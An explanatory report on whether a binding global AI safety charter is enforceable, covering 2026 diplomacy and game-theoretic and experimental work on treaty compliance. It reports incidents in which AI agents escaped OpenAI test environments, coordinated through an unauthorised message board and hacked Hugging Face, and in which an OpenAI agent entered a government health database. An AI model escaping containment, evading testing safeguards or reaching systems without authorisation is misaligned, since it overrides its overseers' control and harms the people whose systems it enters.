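# Can a binding global charter on AI safety be enforced?

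## What a binding charter would be, and who wants one

A binding global charter on AI safety would be a treaty in which states accept legal duties over how companies and governments build, test and release the most capable AI systems. States have so far negotiated no such treaty. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards for AI and help check who follows them. US President Donald Trump rejected any such scheme the next day.

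Some governments, investors and firms would gain from breaking a charter or from keeping it from applying to them, and there is no authority above states to stop them. States still keep many agreements under those conditions. Whether they would keep one on AI depends partly on what it required and of whom.

### What makes an agreement binding

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it, whether or not anyone can punish a breach. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that creates no legal obligation. The tone of a text is a poor guide to whether it is binding. Six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and it provides for internal controls, outside assessment and a board committee to receive the results. All of these commitments are voluntary, according to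 the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

States usually become bound by a treaty in two steps. A government first signs the treaty. Signing shows support for the text and, under the general law of treaties, obliges the government not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratification. The government then ratifies the treaty, formally agreeing to be bound, often after a vote in the legislature. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent. Most large treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them, and a state that never ratifies is not bound by the treaty's duties.

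Compliance is conduct that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or outcomes that the agreement causes. A country with no company able to carry out a very large training run would comply with a ceiling on such runs, but the ceiling would have no effect on its conduct. Verification is the gathering and checking of information to establish whether parties comply. Enforcement covers measures that penalize or reverse a breach, such as trade restrictions, fines or denial of supplies. An agreement can provide for verification without including any means of enforcement.

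International law has no general police force. Inside a country, officers can enforce a court's order against a company. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officers to enforce its rulings. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to peace, but each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can therefore each block action by the one global body with broad powers of coercion. That leaves mostly self-help, in which states injured by a breach suspend their own obligations, restrict trade or withhold supplies.

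A treaty also doesn't normally bind companies directly. A state that has ratified it imposes its duties on firms within its jurisdiction, through a new or existing law. Much therefore depends on a developer's home government, as two events in 2026 showed. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models of the American company Anthropic. The company took both offline to comply, although it thought the ban unwarranted, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). In October the administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving early access to Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A charter that promised foreign evaluators early access to American models would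 depend on American law, or at least on American permission.

### Frontier AI, compute and chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running it over very large amounts of text, images and other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model. Engineers count a training run's total in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with decimals. AI chips carry out huge numbers of these steps at once, and frontier developers link many thousands of chips in data centres. Regulators are interested in compute because it is physical. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs land and a great deal of electricity. A finished model, by contrast, is a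 set of files that anyone who holds them can copy. The most capable models also change over time, so a duty tied to a fixed number of FLOP will gradually stop matching the systems its drafters had in mind.

### What a charter might require

Testing before release would require developers to check a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Independent evaluation would have people outside the company do this testing or check it. Its value would depend on how much of the model and the company's records they can see. Incident reporting would require companies or governments to tell others when a system has caused harm or come close to it. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, has compared this with international aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent accidents, according to The Independent Singapore's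 *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*.

Limits on training go further, since they forbid work that a developer may want to do. A treaty could cap the compute in a single run or tie the limit to what a model can do. Fortune (2024) reported that scientists wanted an international body to ensure that states adopt model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", which are levels of ability that trigger a duty once a model reaches them. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked in October 2026 for containment standards that would require developers to keep frontier models cut off from external networks at first, under independent oversight. They also want an international body to keep an eventually public registry of serious security incidents.

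The strictest demand is for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at almost all intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, has published a statement calling for such a ban. The signatories would lift it only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably.

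### The Call of September 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of OpenAI's test environments. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the episode in a brief just as the General Assembly opened in September. In a letter that Fortune (2026) covered at the end of July, AI company staff had already asked for internationally coordinated tools to verify a slowdown, so that every company would face the same rules at the same time.

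Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. Støre presented it as a response to worries that representatives of AI companies had themselves expressed, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The published text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), does not name the Hugging Face attack, but it refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorisation. It contains three demands:

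1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
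3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The Call's wording is cautious on enforcement. The demand for "mandatory" testing is addressed to companies, but only governments can make testing a legal duty. The third demand is to "explore" an institution, and its listed functions do not include punishing anyone. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency, testing regime or thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate all of these.

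The first 22 signatories included the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain, the presidents of Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, and foreign ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Two signatories were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nine more countries joined soon after, The Independent Singapore reported. According to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October to discuss the next steps, and experts from interested states were then to discuss possible international mechanisms.

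The first list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea or Russia. The two AI powers, the United States and China, were still absent in late October. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου* observes that the governments pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use frontier AI and do not host the companies that make it.

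As president of the Security Council that month, France took another route and convened a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. The Council deals with threats to peace, so France had to show that AI belonged there. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

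According to Reporter.gr, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed the UN that day. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei's proposals included an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

### What governments and campaigners want

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the 2025 UN General Assembly, asks governments to agree on limits that no one may cross. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) set the end of 2026 as the deadline. More than 300 prominent figures back the campaign, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Some of the limits would apply to what people do with AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using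 it for mass surveillance. Others would apply to what a system can do, such as copying itself without human involvement. According to Jackson's *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (2025), the campaigners suggest that states first draft the limits, scientists then publish standards for checking them, international forums endorse them, and negotiators finally write a treaty.

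They argue for acting at once because human control over AI will become harder to exert as systems grow more capable, so a government that waits for clearer evidence may no longer be able to act on it. *International Governance* argues that national law cannot solve this problem alone, because no country has a monopoly on AI development and strict rules in one country don't bind developers elsewhere. The October scientists add that voluntary industry commitments are not enough. The demand has also spread beyond experts and former politicians. On 3 October, more than 60 well-known online creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

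Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the one for climate change, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A framework convention sets aims and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The 1992 climate convention established regular meetings and reporting, and states negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement under it years later.

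Governments that cannot yet agree on a limit may still agree on a place to negotiate one. They can add protocols later as the technology changes, which it does faster than diplomats can redraft a treaty. Balakrishnan stressed that the UN has universal membership, so countries without AI companies would have a voice from the start. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* treats both fair access to AI's benefits and protection from its dangers as goals that require cooperation. Wong proposes a similarly gradual approach to incident reporting, in which interested countries would run a pilot, learn what works and build confidence before attempting anything wider.

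Some of the institutions for this approach already exist. The UN has its Scientific Panel, and it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). António Guterres, the departing secretary-general, welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian initiative and called for work towards a multilateral risk framework with independent oversight.

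Others doubt that universal agreement will come in time and want willing countries to start without the rest. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article published after the AI summit in New Delhi, argues that "middle powers" such as India, Brazil and Canada should do so. The US and China can each cite the other's acceleration as a reason not to slow down, so either could stall a process that needs both at the outset. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits.

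In June, French President Emmanuel Macron urged the G7 democracies to regulate advanced AI together, a coalition that would include the United States but not China. France later won support from governments and companies for its own declaration, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to advance international standards, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

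The United States opposes any move toward global governance of AI. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He accepted that frontier AI was advancing fast but denied that this was a reason to halt development or restrict it through new global structures.

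The main American argument is that the leader in a technology has the most to lose from sharing control of it. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, China's president, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He still promised to follow the technology closely and to keep the American lead safely and responsibly, and he agreed with Xi on a hotline for high-risk incidents. At home, the White House Accord leaves each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, though its text allows that the commitments might one day be written into law.

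China supports international rules but rejects a slower pace. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the UN had an important role and called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also defended each country's freedom to choose its AI suppliers and attacked American efforts to build supply chains that exclude China. China has also backed its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July.

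In September, Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed his essay as fearmongering, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times. Amodei had paired the slowdown with tighter US export controls on AI technology to preserve the democracies' lead. To Beijing, such a plan can look like freezing the race while China is behind. The article also argues that Chinese models are closing the gap and that China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a limit now would constrain China just as its advantages began to matter.

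Companies face a similar suspicion. Altman told the G7 in June that the world needed a forum to establish accepted standards for testing, and he, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call. Critics of such rules fear regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they govern more than the public. Much of the cost of testing, outside evaluation and reporting is the same for small firms as for large ones, so established companies can absorb it more easily than newcomers. Large developers also employ many of the experts governments would consult on the standards. If the rules were global, a newcomer could not escape them by moving to another country.

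The Brussels Times article gives commercial background to the suspicion, reporting that American models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to competing models, fell from about 70 per cent to closer to 30 per cent in the year before it appeared. The Center for AI Safety reported that a lawsuit in the United States already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking competition law by agreeing to hold back the quality of their products and how fast they improve.

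Some opponents of a new global regime think it is unnecessary. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two of the October letter's signatories, did not sign it and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, thinks the bloc's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

Concern about the power of large firms can also be a reason to demand regulation. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the General Assembly that a handful of technology companies were running a race without ethical boundaries and bypassing the UN. He concluded that failing to regulate them would be an "unforgivable historical omission".

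## Models of when states keep an agreement

A charter would last only if the states able to break it had reasons to keep it. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it because of how the others would respond to a violation. Economists and political scientists study such agreements with formal models, in which they derive conclusions from a few simplifying assumptions. These models can show how quickly cheating must be detected for states to gain nothing from it, or why treaties with many members are often weak. Whether the assumptions hold for AI is a separate question that the models can't settle, and many of the numbers used in them are illustrative rather than measured.

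### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two states have agreed to limit the training of frontier AI. In each period, a state either complies or secretly cheats. If both comply, each receives R, and if both cheat, each receives P. If only one cheats, it receives T and the other receives S. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. If the states chose only once, both would cheat, because cheating brings a higher payoff whatever the other does (T > R and P > S). Each would then receive P, although both would prefer R.

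Repeated interaction gives each state a reason to comply, because a state that cheats can lose the other's cooperation in later periods. How strongly this deters cheating depends on d, the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 1 counts as 0.9 when it comes one period from now and 0.81 when it comes two periods from now. Impatient leaders have a low d, and so do leaders who expect the agreement to collapse soon for other reasons.

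Suppose one state cheats, the other discovers this after k periods, and the other then cheats too, for good. The cheat receives T for k periods and P in every later period. By complying it would have received R throughout. The weighted totals are:

- complying: R/(1 − d)
- cheating: [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d)

Complying is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k, which rearranges to:

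d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

On the right, T − R is what a cheating state gains in each period before discovery, and T − P is how far its payoff falls once retaliation begins. On the left, d^k is the weight that a state deciding whether to cheat gives to the moment when retaliation would start. A longer lag makes that weight smaller.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, with each period lasting a quarter of a year, the bound is 2/4, or 0.5. The agreement holds if discovery takes six quarters, when d^k is about 0.53, but fails if it takes seven, when d^k is about 0.48. Complying is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a lag of six quarters and 30.9 with a lag of seven. If the payoff from cheating alone were 8 instead of 5, discovery would have to come within three quarters. With the original payoffs, more patient states (d = 0.95) could tolerate a lag of thirteen quarters.

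Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat in every period, both will cheat, because neither can gain by complying alone. S matters to a state deciding whether to join, although it isn't in the condition, because a deceived state receives S until it discovers the cheating.

The calculation also assumes that retaliation reduces the cheating state's payoff to P. But if by the time of discovery that state has trained a system that gives it a lasting military or commercial lead, it receives a higher payoff, W, in every later period, and W replaces P in the condition. With W at 2, the bound rises to 0.67 and discovery must come within three quarters. With W at 3, equal to R, the bound is 1, and cheating is the better choice even if the other state discovers it after a single quarter.

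If nothing the other state does can lower W, threatening harsher punishment is useless, so the other state has to discover the breach before the lead exists. If a forbidden system takes four quarters to build, a state that discovers the project in the third quarter can still respond as in the original example, but a state that discovers it in the fifth is too late.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

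Permanent retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out. In the example, both states keep receiving 1 a quarter when they could return to 3, so each has a reason to forgive. A state that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would still want to carry out the punishment after a violation.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied that test to treaties on shared resources such as the ozone layer. He also built a second model, in which countries choose whether to sign, and the treaty's terms and the behavior of non-signatories depend on which countries do. In both models, a treaty that no third party can enforce achieves little when many countries share the resource, because each can free-ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself.

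A small example shows how this limits membership. Each unit of effort by any country gives every country a benefit of 1, and a country that makes q units of effort loses q²/2. A country acting alone makes 1 unit. Coalition members count each other's benefits as well as their own, so in a coalition of three each makes 3 units. Ignoring outsiders, each member gains 9 and loses 4.5, a net gain of 4.5. If one member leaves, it makes 1 unit and the remaining two cut their effort to 2 units each. The leaver gains 5 and loses 0.5, so it also nets 4.5 and is indifferent between staying and leaving. In a coalition of four, each member nets 8 but would net 9.5 by leaving, so the coalition collapses.

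Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, finds the same pattern in a simple climate model with identical countries. The only stable coalitions have two or three members, however many countries there are. Ten countries would form five pairs, and their average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level, compared with a tenth if each acted alone. Countries can have a broad treaty only if it requires little of each of them. In the small example, if all ten countries agree to make q units each, a country that leaves while the others carry on gains (q − 1)²/2. This gain is close to zero when q is just above 1, but it is 40.5 at the efficient level of 10 units.

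Trade measures can change the result by adding a cost from outside the original game. If a tariff cost each outsider 2, all ten countries would stay in a treaty that required 3 units of effort from each. Nordhaus proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would bring in most countries as long as the agreed price was no more than about $50 a ton. According to Nordhaus, Barrett's later review of existing treaties found very few that had made countries invest much more in a global public good than they would have alone. Those that succeeded had outside penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

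Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, is more cautious about such measures. He argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, and that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. A tariff also costs the country that imposes it, so a country outside the treaty may doubt that the members will impose one.

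The number of countries is less of an obstacle for frontier AI than for climate. The United States and China host most of the leading developers, so a coalition of the two could initially cover most of the activity. But a tariff could not cheaply keep either country in the agreement, and strict rules in both would give companies a reason to develop models elsewhere. Bourany (2024) describes a similar problem with carbon taxes, which shift economic activity and emissions to other countries and so strengthen the incentive to free-ride.

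### Why most states comply with most treaties

These models treat cheating as a calculated choice. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought this was usually the wrong starting assumption. In *On Compliance* (1993), they assume instead that states generally intend to keep the treaties they ratify. They concede that nobody can verify this statistically, since it is unclear, for example, how to count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

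They give three reasons for the assumption. Officials have little time, and following an existing rule takes less of it than recalculating costs and benefits. States also bargain at length, at home and abroad, before they consent to a treaty, so the final text reflects their interests to some degree. And governments feel bound by law, or they would not spend years arguing over wording.

In this view, most apparent breaches come from unclear language, from governments' inability to carry out what they promised, or from the time that social and economic change takes. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, although a treaty with the Soviet Union prohibited tests of missile-defence "components". A special legal unit with secret rules reviewed each test and usually approved it because of limits on power or design that the testers knew about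 but outsiders could not necessarily observe. AI could produce similar disputes if a developer claimed that safeguards kept a model below a forbidden level of ability, but foreign governments couldn't examine those safeguards.

Any government can comply with a ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere by not testing them. A treaty to reduce sulphur dioxide is harder to carry out because the government has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes legislation, regulators, scientific judgment and money. A charter on frontier AI would have the same problem wherever companies rather than governments train the models, so a state could sign in good faith and still fail to comply.

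Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only mean that states choose easy treaties. They imagine a school board member who compares concerts in two districts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras now play easier music.

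Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a repeated game to work out how much punishment is needed to sustain a treaty of a given depth. In their example, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and value the next period at 0.95 times the current one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each state would answer a breach with two periods of retaliation. As cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying, so deeper cuts need longer retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent.

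The historical record that Downs and colleagues offer fits this fairly well. The first American–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles mostly froze launchers at existing numbers, and the second left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed on deeper and deeper cuts. Members of the old trade regime had authorised sanctions only once, but under the World Trade Organization's new rules authorisation became automatic unless every member objected. The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic warheads are harder to explain, since they were deep but contained no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was changing so much that its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties.

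Chayes and Chayes concede part of this argument. They accept that essential parties may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, and that the result may be a looser agreement. They also cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that found only forty theoretically interesting cases of inconvenient commitments. So few cases could mean that the United States keeps its word, or that it rarely makes promises likely to become inconvenient.

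Their argument is stronger for a charter limited to incident reporting, where help with laws and technical staff might matter more than threats. The tariff model is the better guide to a cap on training, which would require a leading developer's home state to give up something it wants. Good compliance with a reporting duty would therefore be weak evidence that states would also respect a cap.

### Why states refuse inspections

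States often refuse more inspection, even though it would seem to solve the problem of slow detection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model in which one state may arm and another may monitor it. Under any agreement, monitoring must reveal enough to deter the first state from arming in secret, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain by attacking or building up its own forces instead of keeping the deal. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible.

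In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state would know of a breach at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. It would therefore lose nothing by trying an agreement, and both states would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that secrecy alone does not explain why arms control fails, since a state can choose to admit inspectors, but it fears how its rival would use the other things they learn.

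Iraq is their clearest example. Between the 1991 Gulf War and the invasion of 2003, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, but it was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visit could reveal how his guards protected him. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the most sensitive visits, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it still had something to hide.

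The trade-off is milder when states can check a limit from outside. After the First World War, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They did not limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Outside monitoring worked much better for the number of ships than for their size. Coe and Vaynman argue that spies could count ships reliably and that small excesses in size hardly mattered. But Downs and colleagues cite research that found the United States missed most of Japan's violations, including a cruiser 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

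Careful design can also reduce the conflict. In the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides later agreed on narrower ones. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a forbidden type without revealing the details of permitted ones. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would work on the same principle, provided both sides trusted it and neither could infiltrate it.

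Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases show that the trade-off mattered in some very large arms races but not how often it prevents agreements. AI has several of the conditions that make the trade-off worse. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive where a capability is small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian activity, which is why they regard cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. A large data centre is easy to find, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted service. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn a company's methods, see military work or find weaknesses that a foreign intelligence service could exploit. Whether technical methods could distinguish the two uses without exposing this other information is partly an engineering problem.

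### Governments that answer to voters and companies

The models so far treat a state as a single decision-maker. In 1988 the American political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with foreign governments and with its own legislature, ministries, companies and voters at the same time. An agreement has to be acceptable at both levels. A government may choose to break its word, but it may also be unable to keep it because its legislature refuses to ratify the treaty or pass the laws it requires. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the Law of the Sea treaty, which a new American administration found unacceptable after more than ten years of negotiation.

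Opposition at home can also help a negotiator, because foreign governments know that a text less favourable to the negotiator's country would not pass. When all 100 US senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. An American negotiator could use that threat to win better terms, but it would also give other governments reason to doubt that the United States would ratify what it signed.

Economists often model lobbying by giving the government a payoff that combines the country's general welfare with what organised interests offer. In the earlier example, suppose AI companies reward their government with 1 extra unit for each quarter it lets them train without limits. T rises from 5 to 6 and P from 1 to 2, while R stays at 3. The bound rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the longest lag at which the agreement holds falls from six quarters to two. If the reward reaches 2 units, P equals R and the government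 gains nothing from an agreement. Companies that want foreign rivals to face the same limits would have the opposite effect, because they would reward their government for complying.

Elections can produce weak treaties even without lobbying. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) models a government that negotiates a treaty before an election. If the treaty is strong, or if there is no treaty, the government and its challenger would act much alike after winning. Under a weak treaty, one might comply and the other might not, which gives voters a reason to care who wins. The government can therefore choose terms that work to its advantage. Battaglini and Harstad conclude that politicians tend to negotiate treaties that are too ambitious and may not be carried out in full. Such treaties also rely too much on investment in technology, which makes later compliance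 cheaper, and too little on sanctions.

Downs and colleagues argue instead that treaties without sanctions lack them because they require little. If they are right, these treaties should have modest targets and high compliance. Battaglini and Harstad expect ambitious targets that governments may miss, though they describe their own evidence for this as preliminary. An AI charter could fail in the way Battaglini and Harstad describe if leaders signed a strict limit without penalties and counted on future safety research to make it easy to meet.

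### Which assumptions fit AI

Some of these models' assumptions fit AI reasonably well. The main states deal with each other repeatedly, over trade and security as well as AI, so each has many ways to respond to a breach. The small number of leading developers also makes it easier to identify whose cooperation matters.

The order of the payoffs is more doubtful. If a government believes that an uncontrolled system would endanger its own country as much as others, cheating alone (T) may be worth less to it than joint compliance (R). The bound is then negative, and the government has no reason to cheat at any lag, provided it expects the other side to comply. A government that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner permanent dominance would see W as greater than R, so no later punishment could deter it once that lead was within reach. A state confident of winning an open race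 may even prefer P to R, and so would not sign.

Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a cost that both sides would like to avoid. Frontier AI also earns money and has many civilian uses, so states would give up more by limiting it than by limiting missiles. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma of arms control, since states want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian technology. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made land forces easier to monitor by banning all military and civilian motor vehicles, but at a great cost to their economies. A ban on all large AI data centres would likewise make monitoring easier at a great economic cost.

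The models also assume that a state knows whether it is cheating. A company could breach a charter without its government's knowledge, and retaliation against the state would then punish a government that had meant to comply. Payoffs also change over time, whereas the repeated game holds them constant. If developers learned to train a forbidden system in two quarters instead of four, an inspection schedule that was fast enough when states signed the charter would become too slow.

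## Experiments and simulations of agreements under threat

Formal models assume that players work out what is in their interest and then do it. Economists and psychologists test that assumption in laboratory games played for real money. In the games most similar to an AI charter, a group can pay to prevent a loss that would fall on every member. Tabletop exercises are closer to real politics but much less controlled. Participants play governments and companies in an imagined AI race, and the organisers watch whether they reach a deal.

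### Paying to avert a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave six players €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, an average of €20 per player, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing it all. The experimenters set that risk at 90, 50 or 10 per cent.

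A player who gives €20 in a group that reaches its target keeps €20. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps €40 if lucky, or an average of €4 when the risk of loss is 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. The groups had a clear reason to pay only at the highest risk, and even then only about half of them reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018). Free-riding need not explain all of these failures. A player who expects the others to stop paying has good reason to stop too, because contributing to a group that fails brings no benefit.

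Communication helps with this problem. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), players could propose a group target and pledge contributions, and every group that knew the exact target succeeded. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an earlier game in which the software made rich players give nothing for three rounds while poor players gave the maximum. The rich went on giving much less afterwards, but groups avoided the loss far more often if players could exchange pledges. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that communication helped even in culturally mixed groups, though it did not change the behaviour of genuine free riders. These results support holding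 regular meetings under a framework convention, at least where governments agree on what they have to prevent.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players first announced non-binding proposals and pledges, then contributed once.

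When players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one player gave far less than he or she had pledged. When players knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. Groups did much worse when they knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. Of these 20 groups, half of which were also unsure of the size of the loss, 16 gave so little that they were certain to suffer it. The other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of the loss, and all four suffered it.

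The average contribution fell from 151 chips with full knowledge to 77 when only the threshold was uncertain. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged, but most gave less than they had pledged when it was uncertain.

The value of one extra chip explains the change. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have given their shares, withholding one chip causes the whole €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere in a 100-chip range, one more chip cuts the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Buying it pays only if €15 divided by the width of the range is at least €0.95, so the range can be no wider than about 15.8 chips.

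Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that dividing line with five versions of the game and ten groups in each:

| Possible threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
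| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

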